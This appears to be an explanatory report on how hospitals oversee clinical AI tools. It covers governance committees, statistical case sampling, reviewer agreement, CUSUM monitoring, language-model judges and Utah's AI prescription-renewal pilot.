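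*AEGIS* classifies Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and finds no specified method for detecting drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change. It proposes an automated system that compares a model's performance with fixed thresholds, then approves the model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. This could catch a declining model sooner than an occasional meeting would. But the thresholds apply to the model's performance, so the system wouldn't detect that doctors had begun following the model's errors more often.

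### What other hospitals check

Stanford Health Care assesses proposed AI tools through a process called FURM (fair, useful and reliable models), which includes an ethical review for conflicts between the values built into a tool and those of the people it will affect. The assessment team also simulates how much good the tool would do, given how many patients staff have time to act on, and estimates whether the hospital can afford to keep it running. Of the first six tools assessed this way, two went on to planning and implementation.

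Stanford researchers also built a system for silent testing. In *DEPLOYR*, they used live patient records to test 12 models that predict laboratory results. Each prediction started when a clinician clicked a button, but the result stayed hidden. The models performed differently on new patients than earlier estimates from old records had suggested, which is a good reason to test silently before launch.

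Silent testing can show how often the tool is right, which a hospital needs to know to interpret the tool's acceptance rate. But clinicians don't see the tool's advice during a silent test, so the test can't show whether they would notice when the advice is wrong.

Some committees turn tools down or send them back. UC Davis Health's committee had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some only if a pilot succeeded, according to UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*. The models came from the hospital's own developers, outside companies and Epic, the electronic records company. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) presents a case study of the University of Wisconsin health system, which has set up a process that runs from checking a model's validity to monitoring it in use.

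Bryan Health's process is easier to copy. Joyce and colleagues report that five groups, covering clinical care, technology and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics, each wrote a 12-question assessment. A central workgroup first decides which proposed tools need all five assessments. Serious tools do, for a total of 60 questions. Bryan was still working out how to oversee tools after launch, which is when clinicians can start accepting their recommendations uncritically.

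One British hospital trust examined individual decisions without waiting for incident reports. While introducing an AI that detects fractures, it studied cases in which clinicians and the AI disagreed. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist for other hospitals that draws on the findings. Reviewing disagreements can reveal correct advice that clinicians rejected, but it misses wrong advice that they accepted uncritically, because in those cases the clinician and the AI agree.

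### How common is this kind of oversight?

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports a 2025 survey by the hospital technology executives' association CHIME and the company Censinet, which found that 84% of American health systems had some form of AI steering committee. Only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics. Some of the others may keep a list by hand, but such a list goes out of date quickly when vendors add AI to software that a hospital already owns, and it is unlikely to include a chatbot that a doctor consults on a personal phone.

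Local testing is less common than committees. In an analysis of a 2023 survey, published in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. The questions about accuracy and bias concerned the models, so a hospital could answer yes to both without checking what its clinicians did with the predictions.

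*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The paper's title overstates this finding, because researchers writing about a launch may leave out a committee that exists, and 12 published projects aren't a fair sample of hospitals. Still, these teams cared enough about deployment to write about it, and one might have expected at least a few to describe oversight after launch.

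*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reaches the milder conclusion that hospitals do oversee AI after launch, but unevenly, and that there is little mature evidence from routine care. Hospitals that want to do better have little guidance to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on how to monitor a clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and its guidance was limited.

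### What outside bodies ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and other organisations. The voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance teams from several disciplines, match their precautions to the risk, tell patients about AI and keep monitoring tools after launch. Joyce and colleagues note that it also treats unsafe recommendations and near misses as safety events. By that definition, a wrong recommendation is worth reporting even if the doctor caught it and no patient was harmed.

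CHAI (2025) also publishes a checklist that grades a tool's clinical risk and assigns different people to report the evidence and to review it. Joyce and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to have different people launch a tool and oversee the launch, if possible. A small hospital may struggle to do that, since the only person who understands the software may be the one who installed it.

Hospitals can also seek accreditation specifically for AI. URAC, an American accreditation organisation, runs an AI governance programme, and Gaikwad (2026) writes about going through it in *Under the Microscope*. Accreditation can establish that an organisation has policies and people in place, but finding out whether doctors at an accredited hospital follow fewer wrong recommendations would require data on their decisions.

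ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, collects reports from many hospitals. In 2026 it extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, August 2026). A single hospital might dismiss one odd dosing recommendation, while ECRI could notice the same error at ten hospitals. But the network still depends on someone recognising the error.

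In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part and that Schabacker gave no timetable. Because the project concerns devices, it may not cover decision support tools that fall outside the FDA's device rules, as many tools that recommend drugs do.

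Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal human review gives. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray an AI has read and still not know how often these brief reviews catch serious errors. It needs to decide what reviewers should check and then audit whether the checks work. This advice came from a conference talk and isn't binding, but it comes closer to measuring uncritical acceptance than anything else these outside bodies have asked for.

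#### The EU's human-oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual because it names automation bias in law. Developers of high-risk AI, which includes much medical device software, must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
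- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Another article requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Staying aware of automation bias is a modest demand, and planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's first trial despite their training. A hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a training course without ever learning how often its doctors follow wrong advice. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, the article requires in most cases that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but treatment recommendations have no equivalent rule.

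The Act as passed in 2024 would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

Neither Article 14 nor the Joint Commission's guidance sets a sample size or a review rate. ECRI's network relies on the reports it receives, so it has no set rate either. Hospitals have to decide for themselves whether to review 1% or 20% of their AI-assisted decisions. There is good reason not to set one rate for every tool, since an AI that suggests vitamin doses needs less checking than one that suggests chemotherapy. A rule could instead require each hospital to choose and justify its own rate, but neither Article 14 nor the Joint Commission's guidance does this.

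### Should ethicists sit on these committees?

The best argument for including ethicists is that a tool can pass every technical test and still be designed for the wrong goal. One case Agyei examines is a risk algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. A committee that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions could have approved the algorithm, but an ethicist would have had reason to question using cost to measure illness.

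Treatment tools also contain choices of this kind. The sepsis model ranks treatments only by deaths in hospital. That makes sense for most people, but some patients would accept a higher risk of dying to avoid weeks on machines. For the 68-year-old with returning lung cancer and scarred lungs, the choice between comfort care and radiotherapy that might control the tumour depends on what the patient wants. Someone on the committee should ask which of these choices the tool may rank and which it should leave to the patient and doctor. A doctor or nurse could ask, but this is the ethicist's job, and an ethicist has less reason to want the tool launched.

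In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) give another reason to widen the membership. They argue that a system that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who face more than one kind of disadvantage. They also describe human oversight of medical AI as more symbolic than protective, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the AI's output. Ethicists could end up in the same position.

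Davy van de Sande, Economou and Michel van Genderen argue in a commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, that human judgment protects patients only when the person has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. They were writing mainly about clinicians, but an ethicist who joins a committee for an hour a month may also lack all four.

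Ethics committees most obviously lack the time to review individual decisions. The physician panel in the Kenyan rollout rated 5,666 visits. At ten minutes a visit (an invented but plausible figure), reading each one once would take about 940 hours. An ethics committee of 12 people that meets for two hours a month has 288 person-hours a year, so the same work would fill more than three years of its meetings. Most ethicists also couldn't tell whether a dose was wrong.

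Data matters just as much. Researchers exposed the bias in the cost algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health records. An ethicist who had seen only the developer's presentation might have suspected the problem but couldn't have shown how large it was. To judge whether clinicians accept AI advice uncritically, a committee ideally needs a record of their decisions before and after they saw it. A hospital without a reliable list of its AI tools is unlikely to have such a record.

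Authority is easier to provide, because a hospital can grant it. Schabacker asked hospitals, "Who has the authority?" Somebody must be able to override the tool at once, decide whether to suspend it across a ward, and decide when it is safe to switch back on; these need not be the same person. Joyce and colleagues add that a hospital should plan how staff will work while the tool is off. Otherwise, the committee may hesitate to suspend a tool that the clinic can no longer run without. The person who can turn the tool off doesn't need to be an ethicist, but should have to answer the committee's objections.

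There is little direct evidence on whether committees with ethicists make better decisions about AI. Judging from the arguments alone, ethicists are most useful before launch, when the committee chooses the tool's goals and decides what counts as a wrong recommendation. Clinicians and pharmacists can then review the charts and bring the ethicists the cases they can't agree on. There would probably be many such cases, given how much the Kenyan panel disagreed.

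## How should reviewers choose decisions, and what can a sample reveal?

Case sampling means reviewing a fraction of decisions to judge the quality of all of them. Reviewers should pick most cases at random, add more from the riskiest groups, and include decisions in which the clinician followed the AI. Even then, a sample of 100 cases a month can reveal a common error but will usually contain no example of a rare one. The results also depend on the reviewers, who often disagree about whether a treatment was wrong.

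### Four ways to choose cases

A simple random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, so the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all decisions, including errors that nobody noticed at the time. But reviewers spend most of their time on decisions with nothing wrong.

A stratified sample divides the decisions into groups, such as age bands or types of drug, and draws at random within each. Agweyu and colleagues did this for their 2024 record review in Kenya, taking patients from five age groups in proportion to each group's size. They aimed for 1,500 visits so that they could estimate the rate of an event that occurs in 2% of visits to within about one percentage point.

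Proportional sampling kept the sample's age mix representative, but it included only 14 patients aged 60 or over. None of them received a harmful recommendation, but this is weak reassurance because a true rate of 19% would still produce no harmful recommendations in 14 patients about one time in 20. Older patients tend to take more drugs, so the sample provided the least information about a group in which wrong advice could do a lot of harm. To learn about a small group, reviewers need to sample more of its patients than a proportional sample would include.

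Past errors can show which groups deserve the extra attention. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes a study in which two radiologists read each of 3,779 examinations. Errors were more common than average in CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and less common in ultrasound.

A triggered review starts with an injury, a complaint or an incident report. It is the quickest way to learn about serious harm that somebody has recognised, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Radiology Business reports that imaging specialists at one large academic centre documented a difference of opinion in only 114 of nearly 1.9 million reports. About half of those differences were major. Doctors often settle such differences in conversation and leave no record.

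Software logs can also trigger a review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that hospitals watch for clusters of overrides, near-miss reports and changes in the time users take to process the AI's output. Processing times could help find uncritical acceptance, since a doctor who accepts a chemotherapy dose two seconds after it appears is unlikely to have checked it.

Finally, reviewers can read the cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed, as the British hospital trust did with its fracture detector. This method misses wrong advice that clinicians accepted. In the Kenyan record review, it would have included the 48 visits in which clinicians ignored harmful advice and missed the 25 in which they adopted all of it. The 42 visits in which they adopted part of it might or might not have been included, depending on how the software defined a match.

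Agreement between two doctors can hide errors too. In *“Concordance” Revisited*, panels from three specialties re-examined 119 preliminary CT reports that hospital records listed as "concordant". The emergency physicians gave the worst discrepancy score to 18% of them, the abdominal radiologists to 13% and the internists to 5%. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone reviewing disagreements also review a random sample of agreements, in case both sides made the same mistake.

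### What 100 cases can reveal

Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a month, 1% of them wrong, and reviewers read a random 5%, or 100 decisions. Each decision they read has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is therefore about 63%. In general, if errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* random decisions include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

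If an error occurs once in 1,000 decisions, the same sample has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of including at least one. About two such errors occur each month, and each has a 5% chance of being sampled. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3,000 cases, since 0.999^*n* must fall to 0.05. Reviewing that many at 100 cases a month would take two and a half years.

If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is more than 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they have not yet seen a particular complication.

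The rule gives the highest error rate at which a sample with no errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the error rate is *p*, a sample of *n* decisions contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A month with no errors in 100 sampled cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 60 wrong decisions among the 2,000.

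| Random cases read | Chance of including a 1-in-100 error | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 error | Upper limit on the rate if all are fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (2% of one month) | 33% | 4% | 7.5% |
| 100 (5% of one month) | 63% | 9.5% | 3% |
| 400 (20% of one month) | 98% | 33% | 0.75% |
| 1,200 (5% for a year) | Over 99% | 70% | 0.25% |
| 3,000 (5% for 2.5 years) | Over 99% | 95% | 0.1% |

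These are the chances that the sample contains an error, which the reviewer must still recognise. If reviewers recognise 70% of errors, the chance of finding a 1-in-100 error in 100 cases falls from 63% to about 50%.

A sample can show how common errors are, but a 5% sample will miss about 95% of them. If reviewers find one dangerous dose in a sample of 100 cases from 2,000, there may be about 20 in total, with the other patients still taking the drug at that dose. Someone should then search all the records for the same drug and dose.

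Measuring overreliance takes even more cases, because only wrong recommendations count towards the rate. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, 100 cases include about five wrong recommendations. If clinicians followed three of the five, the overreliance rate in the sample is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The Kenyan reviewers had 115 harmful recommendations from 1,469 visits, so their figure of 58% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, leaving aside any mistakes in their judgments.

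### Reading more of the risky cases

Oversampling means taking more than a proportional share from a group, usually because errors there are more common or more harmful. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 monthly decisions involve high-risk drugs and 5% of them are wrong, while 0.5% of the other 1,800 are wrong. The high-risk group would then contain ten errors and the other group nine.

| | Simple random sample | Oversampling |
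|---|---|---|
| High-risk decisions read | 10 | 60 |
| Other decisions read | 90 | 40 |
| Errors in the sample, on average | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| Chance of at least one error | 62% | 96% |

With the same 100 cases, reviewers see more than three times as many errors. But the board can't report 3.2% as the overall error rate, because the sample contains far too many high-risk decisions to be representative.

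Weighting corrects this. Each of the 60 high-risk cases stands for 200/60, or about 3.3, decisions, and each of the 40 others stands for 1,800/40, or 45. On average, reviewers find three errors in the high-risk cases and 0.2 in the others, so the average estimate is 3 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 45, or about 19 errors, which matches the true total.

However, the estimate is correct only on average, because reviewers find whole errors, not 0.2 of one. If they find three high-risk errors and no others in a month, the estimate is ten errors, and a single error among the other 40 cases raises it to 55. Estimates from a simple random sample of 100 vary about as much, so with either design the board should calculate the overall rate from a year of data.

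Oversampling also depends on guessing correctly where the risk is. The 87-year-old woman with swollen feet was taking furosemide, a common drug that many hospitals would not put on a high-risk list. They would be more likely to include her if they also selected patients by age and number of medicines, for example anyone over 75 who takes five or more.

Software can also rank cases by how likely the AI's diagnosis is to be wrong. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation*, tested this on an AI agent that takes a history, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then rated whether the evidence it had gathered was sufficient, without access to its diagnosis or reasoning. In 551 acute cases, the lower-scoring half contained 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses. Asking the model directly for its confidence was less useful for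 ranking, because more than 60% of cases got a score of 1.0 or 0.95.

The method didn't work when cases came from many specialties or when records lacked imaging. The higher-scoring half was not reliable enough, so the protocol sent every case to a clinician. A hospital can discover this only by reading some of the cases that the software rates as safe. Qiu and colleagues did so before allowing the software to accept any diagnosis without review. They also required the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy to be at least 95%, so that a small sample could not pass by luck.

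### How often reviewers disagree

RADPEER is an American scheme in which radiologists score one another's past readings, with higher scores for worse discrepancies. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), Bender and colleagues had 21 specialist radiologists score the same 25 cases, all of which contained a known discrepancy. Health Imaging reports a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping the four scores into two categories raised kappa only to 0.20. Bender and colleagues concluded that the scores had "little worth".

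Kappa can be much lower than the percentage of agreement. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two reviewers who each pass 90% of cases will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 85%, their kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. The two reviewers in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* agreed on a similar share of hospital records, 30 of 35, but their kappa was 0.59 because less agreement was expected by chance. If a board reports only "85% agreement", readers can't tell whether kappa was low or high.

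Reviewers agree more reliably on whether care harmed a patient than on whether the harm could have been prevented. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had reviewers re-examine the records of 50 patients who had died. The two assessments agreed with a kappa of 0.64 on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only 0.32 on whether the harm was potentially preventable. A board reviewing uncritical acceptance faces the harder question of preventability, because it wants to know whether the clinician should have noticed the AI's mistake.

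In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, agreement between pairs of reviewers rose from kappas of 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they rated cases again. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the final verdicts were right, since a hesitant reviewer may give way to a confident one.

When errors are rare, even a fairly good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms. If ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who recognises 80% of wrong decisions but also objects to 10% of right ones will, on average, flag eight wrong decisions and 99 right ones. The number of reviewers who must agree therefore matters. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 physicians rate 319 case reports to work out how many must agree before a verdict is trustworthy.

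| Reviewers who must all object | Wrong decisions identified | Right decisions condemned | Share of verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Two | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| Three | 5.1 | 1 | 84% |

A single reviewer would report an error rate of 10.7% when the true rate is 1%. Requiring three reviewers to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses half of the real errors. The table assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. Doctors who trained in the same department may make some of the same mistakes, which would make their agreement less informative.

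Reviewers can also be too lenient. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that radiologists report far fewer disagreements under peer review schemes like RADPEER than in blinded studies, where they can disagree on 30% or more of cases. They may be reluctant to criticise colleagues, though blinded studies also tend to contain more abnormal scans. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, scored peer review leads radiologists to under-report errors and very rarely identifies a poor performer. Radiologists reported more errors after departments switched to "peer learning", which uses mistakes to teach rather than to calculate each doctor's error rate. A board that wants honest reviews of AI-assisted decisions should likewise keep them out of clinicians' appraisals.

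Reviewers' ratings need checking too. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one of three physicians called 5.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 87.8% in a later one. The physician had given almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers in the later set, and the researchers discarded those ratings. Without the other two physicians, the researchers would have had less reason to doubt the ratings.

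The 30 physicians in the Kenyan record review attended a half-day workshop and then scored 30 practice records, and the researchers compared their scores with a consensus of four senior colleagues. A second physician scored a random 10% of the real cases without seeing the first physician's scores. Everyone passed the practice test, but it let a reviewer differ slightly from the consensus on up to half of the answers. The test may have been too easy, since one of these reviewers later contributed so many of the most serious findings.

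### Judging the case before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees that the AI and the clinician both chose furosemide already has two reasons to think it was right before reading the chart. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding an AI's verdict from the people who audit it, and cite the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as a warning. Reviewers can avoid this problem by making their own decision before they see either choice. This takes extra time, but reviewers don't have a patient waiting.

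A blinded review of a treatment decision could go like this:

1. Software shows the record as it stood just before the AI gave its advice. It hides the advice, the clinician's decision and what happened to the patient.
2. The reviewer lists every treatment that would be acceptable and any that would be dangerous.
3. The reviewer sees the AI's recommendation and the clinician's decision, unlabelled and in random order, and judges each against the list.
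4. The reviewer learns which was which and what happened to the patient, and can add comments but not change the score.

Asking reviewers to list every acceptable treatment keeps them from marking a decision wrong just because they preferred another. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions that have one right answer, such as whether a note preserved an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions on which good clinicians can differ. Reviewers should resolve disagreements about the first kind of question and record disagreements about the second. In one audit the paper describes, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's warnings mattered.

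Hiding the outcome from reviewers guards against hindsight bias. A dose can look reckless once the reviewer knows that the patient bled, even if it was reasonable at the time.

In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues had two panel members independently judge each possible treatment failure, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them saw the AI's advice or knew whether the clinician had used it. Blinding reviewers in this way is harder when they work from the clinician's notes, which may include text copied from the AI. Using a copy of the notes saved before the advice appeared avoids this problem. The copy also records the clinician's first decision, which is required for the strict measure of uncritical acceptance.

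### Detecting a change over time

A safe tool may become unsafe if the developer updates the model, the patients change, or clinicians stop checking its recommendations. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch. Dolin, Li and colleagues describe most existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue for formal statistical tests.

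A control chart, one of the simplest tools, plots the number of errors reviewers find each month against the number chance could explain. Suppose reviewers check 100 cases a month and normally find two errors. The monthly count then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is the square root of 100 × 0.02 × 0.98. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, at 6.2 errors, so the board investigates any month with seven or more.

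This chart detects a moderate change slowly. If the error rate doubles to 4%, only about 11% of monthly samples will contain seven or more errors, so the board will wait nine months on average for a signal.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller excesses from month to month. Each month, the board adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts three, which is halfway between the normal two and the four that would worry it. If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The board investigates when the total reaches five.

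| Month | Errors found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5: investigate |

The CUSUM signalled even though no month came near seven errors. With these settings, it detects a doubling in errors after about five months on average, compared with nine for the other chart. Each chart would raise a false alarm less than once in 15 years.

Statisticians have monitored surgeons with CUSUM charts that adjust for how ill the patients were. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using the method to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI that grades other AI systems. Such methods suit a hospital board because they need little data. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) suggests that statistical methods could serve as guardrails for AI models.

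A signal doesn't show its cause, since stricter reviewers would produce the same rise as a worse tool. One way to tell them apart is to mix a few old cases into each month's sample. If reviewers now reject decisions they passed a year ago, they have become stricter.

### Letting a language model read every case

Reviewers would need 333 hours a month to read all 2,000 decisions at ten minutes each. A language model could read them in far less time and for very little money. In the Kenyan record review, the AI's advice on all 1,469 visits cost $7.81 in model fees. A model that grades another system's output, which researchers call a "judge", could screen every case and pass the suspicious ones to clinicians.

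*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that language models used as judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but their reliability varied a lot with the task, the scoring criteria and the model. Overall agreement can hide the failures that matter most to a safety board. If experts consider five of 100 decisions dangerous, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time but misses all five dangerous decisions.

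Recent comparisons with clinicians show how widely judges differ.

| Study | What the judge checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakull and colleagues | German letters to cancer patients | The best of six models missed 10% of major errors; the worst setting missed 87% |
| *Judge-dependent safety gains* | Answers to clinical questions | Caught all six unsafe answers, but wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones |
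| A paediatric study described by Abou Mrad and colleagues | Decision-support answers | Judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians called unsafe |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with one planted error | Fairly good at spotting added or altered facts; close to guessing on missing ones |

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, 2026) tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and stronger commercial models might do better. The best setting in their study also raised many false alarms. They conclude that a language model judge can help select cases for clinicians to read but can't replace the clinicians.

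LLM judges have trouble noticing missing facts, which is a serious limitation for reviewing treatment advice. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired complete consultation notes with versions in which a fact had been removed, added or altered. Judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to check. Rewording the instructions didn't help much. It did help to have the model list the facts from the conversation and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two versions of this method still found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

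When treatment advice is wrong, the error is often an omission. The recommendation to give the 87-year-old woman more furosemide contained no false statement, but it didn't mention that diltiazem can cause swelling. A judge might do better with a list of specific questions, such as whether any current drug could explain the new symptom.

Judges can be too lenient or too strict. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found four models more lenient than a strict clinician, and warns that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a study of treatment recommendations, the judge was stricter than the rheumatologists. It rated four cases unacceptable for safety or factual consistency, often because the advice departed from the guideline, while the rheumatologists also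 drew on experience and newer evidence. A hospital that relied on such a judge might investigate doctors for good decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with physicians separately on each criterion, since a judge may assess completeness well and safety badly.

False alarms determine whether screening saves any work. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong and the judge flags 18 of them. If it also flags 45% of the sound decisions, clinicians have 909 decisions to read, of which 2% are wrong. If it flags only 5% of the sound ones, they have 117 to read, of which 15% are wrong. The judge is very useful in the second case, because a random sample of 117 would contain only about one error.

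The two errors the judge missed are among 1,883 cases that nobody reads. Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of those cases, but learning much from the sample takes a long time. If they read 100 and find nothing wrong, the rest could still contain more than 50 errors. A judge built on the same model as the treatment tool is especially likely to make the same mistakes, and Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that models from different companies can do so too.

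### A specimen protocol for a board

This protocol combines the evidence in this section, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Its numbers are starting points for a tool that makes about 2,000 treatment decisions a month, 200 of them high-risk.

1. Keep the records that reviewers need. For every decision, the software saves the notes from before the advice appeared, the advice, the final decision, the time between them and the version of the model.
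2. Begin with a larger sample. Before the tool goes into general use, and again after each change of model, reviewers read 300 high-risk decisions. The tool goes ahead only if none of them contains a serious error, which puts the upper limit for such errors at about 1%.
3. Each month, read 60 high-risk decisions and 40 others, drawn at random from all decisions, whether or not the clinician agreed with the AI. The board weights the results to estimate the overall rate and reports it once a year.
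4. Read every case of reported harm, every complaint and every near miss, plus up to 20 cases flagged by a language model or by unusually fast acceptance. The board counts these separately, because they are not a random sample.
5. Use clinicians or pharmacists who know the field and don't manage the person whose decision they are reading. They judge each case blind, as described above. A second reader gets every case that the first one marked as wrong, mixed with 20 that the first one passed, and doesn't know which is which. A third settles disagreements. At ten minutes a case, the random sample takes about 20 hours a month.
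6. Plot the errors on a CUSUM chart, with limits based on the first six months. If it gives a signal, reviewers read 300 more decisions within two weeks.
7. Agree in advance on what will suspend the tool. The board switches off one type of recommendation on the same day if reviewers confirm a serious error that could recur in other patients, and searches past records for the same advice. It suspends the whole tool if the 300 extra cases confirm that errors have risen, or if reviews fall more than two months behind, because the hospital then no longer knows how safe the tool is.

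The Kenyan trial offers a precedent for the last step. Its independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off software that blocks unsafe advice or directs urgent cases to a clinician removes a safeguard, so the hospital should test what will replace it before the tool goes live.

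## What has Utah's prescription pilot shown about review by sampling?

Utah's pilot has shown little about sampling so far, because its published results come from a phase in which physicians reviewed every case. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew prescriptions for drugs patients already take, whereas the tools in earlier sections mostly advise a clinician, who then decides. The state plans to reduce physician review in stages, until physicians check only 5–10% of the AI's decisions each month. If the pilot reaches that stage, only a pharmacist will look at most of the renewals before patients get the drugs, so the sample will be an important safeguard.

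### What the AI may do

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on 6 January, calling it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

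The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. A request for a renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic network that holds patients' prescription histories.
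3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
4. The AI either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

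The agreement's list of about 190 drugs includes diltiazem and furosemide, both of which the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet was taking. If she asked to renew them, the labels would match and neither drug would be new. The AI would catch the problem only if she mentioned the swelling and the AI connected it with the diltiazem. A physician who later read the exchange would have to make the same connection.

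### From every case to one in ten

The agreement sets out three phases of review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse the cases that the AI passed to physicians every quarter, and the system's overall performance every year.

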